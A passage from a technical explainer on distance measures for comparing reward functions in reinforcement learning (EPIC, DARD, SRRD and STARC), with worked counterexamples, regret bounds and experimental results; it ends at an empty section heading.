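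In the next task, PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. One reward is for being at the centre and the other is a shaped version of it, so the correct distance between them is 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. NPEC failed because its search didn't find the best match, and ERC failed because the starting position varied. For 25 comparisons, NPEC took over eight hours and EPIC took under two hours. A rougher version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training policies on the five rewards took about four hours.

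ERC did better than EPIC in one respect in Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflip reward, whereas ERC gave a smaller distance when both rewards favoured the same direction.

The most demanding test used PointMaze, in which an agent must get around a wall to a goal. The researchers learned rewards from direct reward labels, from comparisons between short trajectories, and from expert demonstrations. For the demonstrations, they used two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together. They also wrote a deliberately bad reward, Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

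They computed each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward and measured the true return, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
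|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the good ones still worked after the wall moved. It didn't predict smaller differences. In the changed maze, policies trained on the comparison-based reward did better than policies trained on the true reward, so something besides the reward's accuracy affected training. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of about −5, so evaluating only those policies would not have shown how bad the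 rewards were.

EPIC ranked the learned rewards in the same order under all three sets of transitions, and none of its distances changed by as much as a factor of two. NPEC was much less stable. It put the states-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison-based reward under the random policy, but only twice as far under the expert.

The results for Mirage show how much EPIC still depends on coverage. The expert never goes near the mirage and the random policy rarely does, so Mirage looks almost perfect under both. The mixture gets around the wall and then wanders, so using it reveals the problem. In another test, the researchers confined a random policy to a small square that didn't contain the goal. The EPIC distances were nearly equal, at 0.705 for the reward learned from labels and 0.713 for the states-only AIRL reward, despite the large difference in quality.

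Skalse and colleagues later ran a broader test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments. EPIC's distance had a correlation of 0.778 with regret. When they kept EPIC's canonical form but measured a reward's size by its largest entry instead of its root-mean-square, the correlation dropped as low as 0.052.

Researchers still use EPIC to evaluate learned rewards. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses it to score predictions in a benchmark where rewards depend only on the state, so EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between the raw rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that its training method brought rewards computed by vision-language models closer to the true reward, as measured by EPIC, in every environment tested.

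*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward to get better results from the trained agent. The agents improved, but their rewards got no closer to the benchmark's own reward in EPIC distance. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of robot tasks and +0.08 on another, so a large EPIC distance is weak evidence that a reward will train a bad agent. These results are consistent with the regret bound, which guarantees good policies only at very small distances.

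### Rewards that no policy can influence

The regret bound scales with the size of the reward. Skalse and colleagues argue that it should instead scale with the attainable range, the difference in value between the best and worst policies, because what matters in practice is how much an agent loses out of what it could have gained. They call a distance sound if it limits regret as a share of this range, and they prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment.

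A small invented game shows how EPIC can fail. In each round, a player presses a left or right button, and a fair coin then lands heads or tails regardless of the button. Both candidate reward functions give 10 for heads and −10 for tails. The first also gives 1 for pressing left, and the second gives 1 for pressing right. The coin contributes nothing on average, so the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. A player who optimizes the wrong one gets the lowest possible expected return under the other. Yet with uniform distributions the EPIC distance between them is only 0.05, because the coin rewards dominate the correlation.

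Raising the coin payments to 100 and −100 reduces the distance to 0.005, but the rewards conflict as much as before. The regret bound still holds because the size of the reward grows tenfold as the distance shrinks tenfold. With either set of payments, the bound is about 16/(1 − γ), although the player can never lose more than 1/(1 − γ).

The general proof by Skalse and colleagues works the same way. They take a reward and its negative, scale both down, and add the same large S'-redistribution to each. The redistribution doesn't affect the value of any policy, but it makes the EPIC distance between the two rewards nearly zero. In a deterministic environment, the redistribution can consist of rewards for transitions that never happen.

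EPIC's unit also causes a problem in this game. Scaling the canonical form to size 1 shrinks the player's preference for the left button to 0.1 per round. Without the coin payments, the same preference would become 2 per round. A planner that compares values across candidates would then weight the same preference very differently because of payments it can't influence.

EPIC's low distance in this game is partly defensible, because EPIC ignores the environment and so can't account for the coin being fair. If one button raised the chance of heads by more than five percentage points compared with the other, the coin payments would outweigh the bonus, and the same button would be best under both rewards. The rewards agree in many possible environments. Skalse and colleagues extended the regret bound to cover any switch to a policy that is at least as good under the second reward, with a constant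 that holds for every environment. EPIC's guarantee therefore applies across environments, but it may be of little use in the one where the agent operates.

Another objection is harder to answer by appealing to unknown environments. Skalse and colleagues found pairs of reward functions that order all policies identically in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance. To adapt their example, suppose an agent in a two-room house is rewarded only for ringing a bell in the hall. One reward function gives 1 for ringing if the agent then stays in the hall and 0.1 if it ends up in the kitchen. The other swaps these amounts. Under both, a policy's value is a positive number times how often it rings the bell, with early rings counting more. That number depends on the environment and the reward function but not on the policy, so the two functions always rank policies the same way.

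With two actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.70, about the same as for unrelated rewards. EPIC treats rewards as equivalent only if one potential and one scale factor relate them everywhere, but here the scale factor differs between environments. Skalse and colleagues call a distance complete if a large value always implies substantial regret for some pair of policies, and this example shows that EPIC is not complete.

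Because EPIC ignores the environment, its averages pair each state with randomly drawn next states, including ones the agent could never reach from there in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions because its training data never included them.

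## DARD and SRRD: canonical forms for transitions that can occur

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a home robot jumping across a room in a single step. A learned reward may assign any value to such a jump, and the error then spreads to the canonical rewards of ordinary transitions.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, demonstrated the fault in Bouncing Balls, a simulation in which an agent steers to a goal among moving balls. The paper tested a reward that was correct on possible transitions and noise on impossible ones. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, close to the 0.71 of unrelated rewards. Yet policies trained on it did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward.

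### The canonical form of DARD

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose which transitions go into the averages. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

It looks like EPIC's, but the next states are no longer random draws from all states. The transition model supplies S' as a state that can follow s, and S'' as a state that can follow s'. The action A still comes from a broad distribution that the designer chooses. Each term has a job in removing a potential Φ:

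| Term | Transitions it covers | What shaping adds to it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | The one being canonicalized | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s', A, S'') | Steps onward from s' | γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s, A, S') | All steps available from s | −γΦ(S') + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S', A, S'') | Steps from successors of s to successors of s' | −γ²Φ(S'') + γΦ(S') |

The last column sums to zero, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same canonical form. DARD then computes the Pearson distance between canonical forms, as EPIC does.

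The cancellation works for any transition model, even an inaccurate one, so model errors can't make two shaped versions of the same reward look different. An inaccurate model can still hide real differences between rewards. For example, if a traffic model never predicts collisions, DARD may treat two rewards that differ only on collisions as equivalent, unless the comparison data include collisions.

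The fourth term is the weak point because it can include transitions that cannot occur. S'' follows s', but it may not be able to follow S', which is another successor of s. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such transitions are at least close to realistic ones.

### Experiments with learned rewards

The researchers compared DARD and EPIC in Bouncing Balls and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They trained one network on reward labels that included shaping and another on comparisons between trajectories. They measured each network's distance from the true reward, using transitions from a random policy and from an expert. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table gives averages over five runs.

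| Reward | DARD, random / expert | EPIC, random / expert | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls: true reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls: labels | 0.028 / 0.013 | 0.690 / 0.613 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls: comparisons | 0.110 / 0.060 | 0.697 / 0.650 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: true reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher: labels | 0.050 / 0.184 | 0.182 / 0.175 | 82.3 |
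| Reacher: comparisons | 0.064 / 0.251 | 0.165 / 0.170 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly, although with random transitions the gap between a good reward and a poor one is only 0.014. The best evidence about the cause of EPIC's error comes from a third network, which the researchers trained on labels for randomly paired states, like the transitions EPIC evaluates. In Bouncing Balls, this training cut the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014.

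These tests favoured DARD somewhat. In Bouncing Balls, the researchers gave the networks input features that they expected to fail on impossible transitions. In Reacher, they lengthened the time step and added a bonus for reaching the goal so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards. DARD does badly without such differences. In the maze that Gleave and colleagues used for EPIC, a reward learned from labels had a DARD distance of 0.195 with random transitions and 0.480 with expert ones, compared with EPIC distances of 0.015 and 0.034. Making the time step five times longer reduced the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048.

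A little algebra shows why. If a reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, so that R(s, a, s') = r(s'), DARD's second and fourth terms cancel and the canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = r(s') − E[r(S')].

This is how much better s' is than the average state the agent could have reached from s. When all those states have nearly the same reward, as they do after a very short step, most of the difference is the network's noise.

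Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model changed little in most cases. The exception was Reacher with expert transitions, where the distance for the reward learned from labels fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model overestimated how far the arm would move from the goal, so it rarely sampled the states near the edge of the goal area, where the rewards disagreed most. The maze results contradict the general claim in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that DARD is more predictive than EPIC, though the claim is fair for learned rewards in environments like these two.

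### A canonical form that changes the task

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's output is not, in general, a shaped version of its input. A shaping term is a function of s' minus a function of s, whereas DARD's fourth term depends on both states jointly. They also say it is unclear whether the output even keeps the original ordering of policies. A small example, not from the literature, shows that it can fail to do so.

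A hiker at a fork takes either the ridge path, which leads to a summit, or the valley path, which leads to a lake, and then stays at the summit or lake forever. Entering the valley earns 6, going from the ridge to the summit earns 10, and every other move, including impossible ones, earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the ridge path is worth 9 and the valley path is worth 6.

Let DARD's action distribution make both paths equally likely. The canonical reward for entering the ridge is then

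0 + 0.9 × 10 − (0 + 6)/2 − 0.9 × (10 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

The 0 in the last bracket is the reward for stepping from the valley straight to the summit, which can't happen. The canonical reward for entering the valley is 6 − 3 = 3, and all later canonical rewards are 0. A planner that used the canonical reward would choose the valley, although the ridge is better under the original reward.

The result also depends on the reward assigned to the impossible step from the valley to the summit. If that reward were −10, the ridge's canonical value would be 6 and the planner would choose correctly. The original values would still be 9 and 6, because no policy makes that move.

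Skalse and colleagues also note that canonicalizing twice may give a different result from canonicalizing once. With impossible moves back at 0, a second pass changes the hiker's canonical values from 1.5 and 3 to −0.75 and 5.25. The canonical form therefore isn't a fixed representative of a class, since canonicalizing it again can change it.

DARD still gives a distance of zero to rewards that differ only by shaping, because it maps them to the same canonical reward. A function that turned every reward into zero would do the same. For planning, the canonical reward must also rank policies as the original does. EPIC's canonical reward meets this requirement because it is always a shaped version of the original, but DARD's does not.

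### Distances that mislead

The missing link between input and output also affects DARD as a measure. Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues worried that two rewards might be close under DARD while regret was unbounded. The hiker example answers part of this question. Suppose one reward gives only the 6 for the valley, and another also gives 10 for reaching the summit, whether from the ridge or, impossibly, from the valley. In both cases the canonical reward is −3 for entering the ridge, 3 for entering the valley and 0 for every later move. If the comparison uses only transitions that can occur, the DARD distance between the two rewards is 0. Yet the valley is better by 6 under the first reward, while the ridge is better by 3 under the second. No bound like EPIC's can therefore hold for DARD when only possible transitions are compared, because it would imply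 zero regret here.

Skalse and colleagues found the opposite error, a large distance between two rewards that never disagree about a policy's value. Their environment has three states, and the agent moves from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 whichever of two actions it takes. Both rewards are 0 on every transition in this cycle, so every policy is worth 0 under both. The rewards differ only on impossible transitions, where the first gives 1 for action a1 and 0 for a2, and the second gives the reverse.

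We compute the distance with γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions. DARD's second and third terms use only steps in the cycle, so they are 0. The fourth term uses the transition from the successor of s to the successor of s', which is a step in the cycle only if s' follows s. The canonical reward is therefore 0 for the six possible transitions, counting both actions. For the twelve impossible ones, the fourth term subtracts 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The first reward becomes 0.55 for a1 and −0.45 for a2, and the second becomes −0.45 for a1 and 0.55 for a2. Over all 18 transitions the correlation is −0.993 and the DARD distance is 0.998, so DARD treats the two rewards as almost exact opposites even though they agree about every policy.

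The example relies on drawing s and s' independently when measuring the distance, as Skalse and colleagues do in their definition of DARD. Wulfe and colleagues allowed other coverage distributions and took their transitions from policies acting in the environment. In the cycle, using only those transitions would leave only zeros, so the correlation would be undefined. But restricting the data to real transitions can also cause errors, as the hiker example shows. Comparing all pairs of states would reveal the difference between the hiker's two rewards, but it would also require evaluating the impossible transitions that DARD was meant to avoid.

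### SRRD: a form for sparse data

A dataset may contain only a few of the possible transitions. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 pairs of a start and an end square, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that the usual sampling formula for EPIC divides by the full number of transitions even when some are missing, which distorts the averages. In their simulation with eight states, the canonical reward of one transition should have been the same for every potential. Its standard deviation across random potentials was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

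Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses six sets of states:

| Set | States in it |
|---|---|
| S1 | Those that can follow s' |
| S2 | Those that can follow s, except terminal states |
| S3 | All states where a sampled transition starts |
| S4 | Those that can follow S3 |
| S5 | Those that can follow S1 |
| S6 | Those that can follow S2 |

The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S1) − R(s, A, S2) − γR(S3, A, S4) + γ²R(S1, A, S5) − γR(S2, A, S6) + γR(S3, A, S6) − γ²R(S4, A, S5)].

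The first two averages are the same as in DARD. The third replaces DARD's problematic fourth term with an average over the whole sample, as in EPIC. This alone would leave the potentials of S1 to S4 in the result. The other four averages remove those potentials, and the potentials of S5 and S6 that they introduce cancel in pairs.

Only the last two averages pair states that may not be connected. Some of the transitions they need should still be in the data, because S2 is part of S3 and S1 is part of S4. SRRD takes more computation than EPIC because, like DARD, it needs a double loop over the sample for each transition, while EPIC can compute its double average once.

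Nyanhongo and colleagues proved upper limits on how much shaping remains when transitions are missing, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward in absolute value, the limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. They assume that the only missing transitions are those between states that the dynamics don't connect.

This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the surviving shaping has the same limit, 2M, in each method's worst case. The results differ because the proof divides this limit by Z times the number of reward terms left in the formula, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. A formula with more terms therefore scores better even if just as much shaping survives. The researchers acknowledge that performance in practice may not follow the theorem's order.

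In experiments on 20-by-20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls, the researchers created a reward and a shaped version of it, so the correct distance between them was 0. They sampled both with a random policy and averaged the distances over 200 trials. As the number of recorded episodes rose from 1 to 2,000, SRRD approached 0 fastest, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, the data always covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did little better than comparing raw rewards. When the researchers added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the methods did about as badly as the raw comparison.

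SRRD can still be inaccurate even where it does better than EPIC and DARD. In another test, the researchers compared shaped samples of a single reward learned for a 15-by-15 grid, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD gave distances between 0.56 and 0.64 depending on the sampling policy, and about 0.58 even with every feasible transition included. EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. All three were much closer to the value for unrelated rewards than to 0.

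The last experiment used the distances to identify which agent, or which type of agent, had produced a set of trajectories. The researchers computed a reward for each set and classified it by the labels of its nearest neighbours. They tested four ways of obtaining rewards in each of seven domains, including the games StarCraft II and Montezuma's Revenge and a database of hospital patients. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. In a drone combat game with one type of inferred reward, SRRD's accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 65.1% for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC, but many margins elsewhere were only one or two percentage points.

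### Whether SRRD is safe to plan with

SRRD has no term that depends jointly on s and s'. Apart from a constant, it adds γg(s') when the agent arrives in a state and subtracts h(s) when it leaves. Leaving terminal states aside, let X1 be a state that can follow x, and X2 one that can follow X1. Then

g(x) = E[R(x, A, X1) + γR(X1, A, X2) − γR(S4, A, X2)],

h(x) = E[R(x, A, X1) + γR(X1, A, X2) − γR(S3, A, X2)].

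If S3 and S4 have the same distribution, g and h are equal and the canonical form is a shaping of the reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues assume this when they prove that regret is at most 32K‖R_A‖D/(1 − γ). This bound is twice EPIC's because the canonical form has eight terms instead of four. It also grows with the size of the reward, so Skalse and colleagues' objection to EPIC's bound applies here too.

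Without that assumption, SRRD can reverse a ranking just as DARD does. Suppose the hiker has the original reward, and 60% of the sampled transitions start at the fork and 10% at each of the other four places. The next states are then the ridge and the valley 30% of the time each, and the summit and the lake 20% each. A step to the summit earns 10 from the ridge and nothing from anywhere else, so it averages 1 from S3 and 3 from S4. The difference, discounted once, adds a spurious −1.8 to each visit to the ridge or the summit, which totals −16.2 over an endless stay. Apart from a constant shared by both routes, the ridge is now worth 9 − 16.2 = −7.2 and the valley is still worth 6.

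Whether the assumption holds depends on how the data were collected. In one long unbroken recording, each next state is also the start of the following transition, so S3 and S4 are nearly identical. In data from separate episodes, S4 contains the terminal states and S3 does not. In the ten-state example that Nyanhongo and colleagues use to illustrate their definitions, two terminal states appear only in S4, and the initial state appears only in S3. Leaving terminal states out of S2 but not S1 creates a further mismatch between g and h for any state that can transition directly to a terminal state. With episodic data, SRRD's canonical form therefore may not have the same best policy as the original reward.

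## STARC: a family of distances tied to worst-case regret

DARD and SRRD account for the environment but can change which policy is best. EPIC preserves the ranking of policies but counts S'-redistribution as a difference between rewards. Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), that avoids both problems. In line with the policy-ordering theorem, the STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling.

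### The three steps

The calculation begins with a canonicalization function c, which must meet three conditions:

- It is linear, so the canonical form of a sum of rewards is the sum of their canonical forms.
- c(R) differs from R only by shaping and S'-redistribution, so it ranks policies as R does.
- Two rewards have the same canonical form if and only if they differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution.

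The next step removes scale by dividing c(R) by its norm, n(c(R)). A norm is a measure of size that is zero only for the zero reward, doubles when the reward doubles, and obeys the triangle inequality. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of all entries, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. If all policies are equally good under R, then c(R) is zero everywhere and is left as zero, without dividing.

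The last step measures how far apart the two results are:

d(R1, R2) = m( c(R1)/n(c(R1)), c(R2)/n(c(R2)) ).

The distance m can be a norm of the difference or any metric within constant factors of such a norm, such as the angle between the two rewards. Skalse's thesis uses the L2 norm for the size and half the L2 norm of the difference for the distance, so the distance ranges from 0 to 1. If the angle between the two canonical forms is θ, this distance equals sin(θ/2).

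### The value-based form

The canonical form that is easiest to compute uses the value function of some fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')].

The environment supplies the next state S', and V^π is the value function of π under R. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. The other two terms shape the reward with V^π as the potential. Shaping R beforehand with a potential Φ lowers V^π by Φ, so the two changes cancel. The result is called the advantage in reinforcement learning. It measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

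For example, suppose the courier can also take a taxi straight home for a reward of 1, and π chooses among the road, the footpath and the taxi at random. The depot is then worth (3 + 4.1 + 1)/3 = 2.7, the ditch −2 and home 0. The canonical reward is 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 for the road, 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 for the taxi and 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−2) − 2.7 = 1.4 for the footpath. Climbing out of the ditch and staying at home both get 0. Changing the footpath's rewards from 10 and 0 to 6 and 4 does not change the canonical form.

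This form doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities, only being able to sample from them. In large environments, a neural network can estimate V^π.

Skalse and colleagues add that V^π may come from a different environment, chosen to make it easy to compute. That works for shaping, which lowers V^π by Φ in every environment, but it fails for S'-redistribution, as the courier's problem shows. Suppose V^π comes from the rainy environment, where the footpath leads home 30% of the time, and π always takes the footpath. The depot is then worth 1.74 under the original reward and 3.34 under the redistributed one. The footpath's canonical reward is therefore 5 − 0.9 − 1.74 = 2.36 for the original and 5 − 0.9 − 3.34 = 0.76 for the redistributed one, even though the two rewards are equivalent in the environment where we are comparing them.

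### The minimal form

A reward function is a list of |S| × |A| × |S| numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The rewards that shaping and S'-redistribution can produce from the zero reward form a linear subspace. Those they can produce from any reward R form a parallel copy of this subspace, and a canonicalization function picks one point from each copy.

The minimal form is the point closest to zero. Under the L2 norm, this point is unique and is found by orthogonal projection. The same holds for weighted L2 norms, which count some transitions more heavily. Under the L1 norm, several points can be equally close to zero, according to Skalse's thesis. Skalse and colleagues recommend the minimal form for theoretical work because it gives tighter regret bounds, but they found that it required too much computation to include in their experiments.

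The thesis also describes a canonical form that projects each reward onto the directions in which occupancy measures differ. For the unweighted L2 norm, this is the minimal form again, by an argument worked out here. The flat subspace contains exactly the rewards that give every policy the same value, which are the rewards perpendicular to every difference between two occupancy measures. Removing a reward's component in the flat subspace therefore leaves its projection onto the directions in which occupancy measures differ.

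For the courier, the two canonical forms are:

| Transition | Value-based form | Minimal form |
|---|---|---|
| Road to home | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Footpath to home or to ditch | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| Taxi to home | −1.70 | −1.75 |
| Ditch to home | 0 | 0.67 |
| Each further step at home | 0 | −0.67 |

Both forms make the footpath worth 1.1 more than the road and the road worth 2 more than the taxi, as in the original reward. But the value-based form gives impossible transitions the same reward as the possible transitions for that state and action, while the minimal form gives them 0. Over all transitions, the L2 size is 3.85 for the value-based form and 2.27 for the minimal form.

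### The attainable range as a unit

Skalse and colleagues proved that the range of policy values, max J − min J, can also be used as the norm n. A pure shaping term has a range of zero without being zero itself, so the range isn't a norm on all rewards. Canonicalization removes this problem. A reward with zero range ranks all policies equally, as the zero reward does, so its canonical form is zero. Dividing a reward by its range, when that is nonzero, makes its best policy worth exactly 1 more than its worst.

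Payments that no policy can influence don't affect this unit. In the button game, where the EPIC distance between two opposed rewards was 0.05, the range is 1/(1 − γ) however large the coin payments are. If π presses buttons at random, the value-based form gives 0.5 for the preferred button and −0.5 for the other. The canonical forms of the two rewards are exact opposites, so their distance on the thesis's scale is 1, the maximum.

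### Soundness and completeness

Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R1 and R2 and all policies π1 and π2 with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

The left side is the loss under R1 from switching from π1 to π2, a switch that R2 doesn't count as a loss. Completeness is the converse guarantee, that a large distance always means a large possible loss. A distance is complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that, for all R1 and R2, some pair of policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1) satisfies

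J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

The distance must also be zero when each reward ranks all policies as equal. U and L may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is sound and complete, so it is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The courier's problem shows how strict this notion of regret is. Let R1 be the reward above, with 1 for the taxi, and let R2 be the same except that it gives 4 for the taxi. The footpath is best under both, so a planner that finds the optimal policy loses nothing by using the wrong reward. But the value-based form of R2 is −0.7 for the road, 0.4 for the footpath and 0.3 for the taxi. On the thesis's scale, the distance between the two rewards is 0.74, or 0.73 with the minimal form.

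The distance is large because the definition covers every pair of policies. Suppose the courier takes the footpath with probability 10/11 and the road otherwise. This policy is worth 4 under both rewards. The taxi is also worth 4 under R2, so the definition allows a switch to it. Under R1 that switch loses 3, out of a range of 3.1. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. The strong definition is useful if a learning algorithm might stop at any point before reaching the optimum.

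### Why both guarantees hold

The set of occupancy measures is a solid with flat sides. Since J is linear in the occupancy measure, each reward has a direction in this solid along which J rises fastest, given by the reward's projection onto the subspace parallel to the solid. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if their directions coincide. If the directions differ by an angle θ, some policy changes leave J2 the same but lower J1, and a larger angle makes the loss larger.

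If the set of occupancy measures were a ball, a simplified case not taken from the literature, the relationship could be calculated exactly. For angles up to 90°, the worst switch would cross the full width of the ball at right angles to R2's direction and lose a share sin θ of R1's range. For larger angles, it would lose the whole range, because moving directly against R1's direction would raise J2. With the minimal form and the thesis's scale, the distance d is sin(θ/2), so the lost share always lies between d and 2d.

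The same reasoning extends to the real set, which isn't a ball. If r is the radius of the largest ball inside the set and D is the greatest distance between two of its points, the lost share is between (2r/D) · d and (D/r) · d. For the courier, the set is a triangle with r = 0.40 and D = 1.41. At a distance of 0.73, the lower limit on the possible loss is 41% of the range, and the true figure is 97%. The upper limit is informative only for distances below about 0.28, because above that it exceeds 100%.

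Skalse and colleagues' proofs cover every STARC distance. The soundness proof uses the fact that if two rewards differ by at most ε on every transition, any policy's values under them differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy that is no worse under one reward can therefore lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the other. They apply this bound to the normalized rewards and then convert the loss back to R1's units. All norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so the argument works for any norm.

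The completeness proof uses a ball inside the set, which exists because policies that take every action with positive probability fill an open region of the set. Two opposite points on the ball have the same value under R2 but different values under R1. Canonical forms other than the projection are tilted relative to the set, and the proof shows that correcting the tilt can shrink an angle only by a limited factor.

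### Agreement up to constant factors

Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Let d1 and d2 be two such distances, and let ρ be the largest share of R1's range that a switch can lose. Because d1 is complete, L1 · d1 ≤ ρ, and because d2 is sound, ρ ≤ U2 · d2, so d1 ≤ (U2/L1) · d2. Swapping d1 and d2 gives a bound in the other direction.

This covers all STARC distances and any future distance with the same two guarantees. If a sequence of learned rewards converges to the true reward under one of these distances, it converges under all of them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that substantial improvements on STARC are unlikely.

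The conclusion holds for the form of the guarantee but not for its accuracy. The constants can be large, and two STARC distances can rank the same two learned rewards differently by closeness to the true reward. In Skalse and colleagues' experiments, the choice of norm made a considerable difference.

### Experiments in random environments

The researchers compared 223 distances, including EPIC, on 49,152 pairs of rewards. They generated 192 environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, in which most transitions had almost no chance of occurring. Two random rewards are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they also moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps to get closer pairs.

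For each pair, they found the optimal policy under each reward and measured the share of the attainable range that it lost under the other reward. They averaged the two losses and calculated how well each distance correlated with this average. The tests therefore cover only optimal policies, while the theorems cover all policies. For the courier's two rewards, this measure of regret would be 0 instead of 97%.

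| Canonical form | L2 for size and distance | L1 for size and distance | Best combination of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| Minimal, removing shaping only | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| Value-based, removing shaping only | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| Value-based (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

With the same norms, the STARC form did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations. With L2 norms, nearly all of the gain came from removing S'-redistribution, since the three forms that remove only shaping did no better than DARD. There was a lot of S'-redistribution to remove because each reward started with an independent random number for every next state, including impossible ones. Much of that variation has little or no effect on policy values.

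The highest score, 0.876, came from combining a form that removes only shaping with a norm that weights transitions by their probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution, because it gives no weight to impossible transitions and little to unlikely ones.

Nyanhongo and colleagues call the improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal and object that value functions take much more computation than EPIC's and DARD's sampling. "Marginal" fits better when each method uses its best norms, because STARC's correlation is then only 0.012 higher than DARD's. With the original L2 norms, STARC leads by more than 0.07. With less suitable norms, the correlation for STARC distances fell as low as 0.707, below that of the original EPIC.

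Correcting for scale mattered even more than canonicalizing. Without the division by n, the value-based form's correlation with regret dropped to between 0.14 and 0.17. Skipping canonicalization but keeping the L2 norms still gave 0.618. The researchers had multiplied most of the rewards by random factors, which don't affect regret as a share of the range but dominate a distance that doesn't correct for them.

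### A continuous environment

The researchers also tried STARC on Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where they could only estimate the distance. They trained a neural network to approximate the value function of a random policy and sampled transitions to estimate the L2 norms. They didn't halve the distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
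| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but the one for the shaped reward is too high, since the correct distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues think this is because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That doesn't explain the last row, where the correct distance is 2 and the estimate is too low. Independent errors in the learned value functions could explain both, since they would make any two rewards look more like unrelated ones, which are about 1.41 apart. These estimates could still help rank several learned rewards, but a regret bound computed from them would be misleading.

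### Later uses and limits

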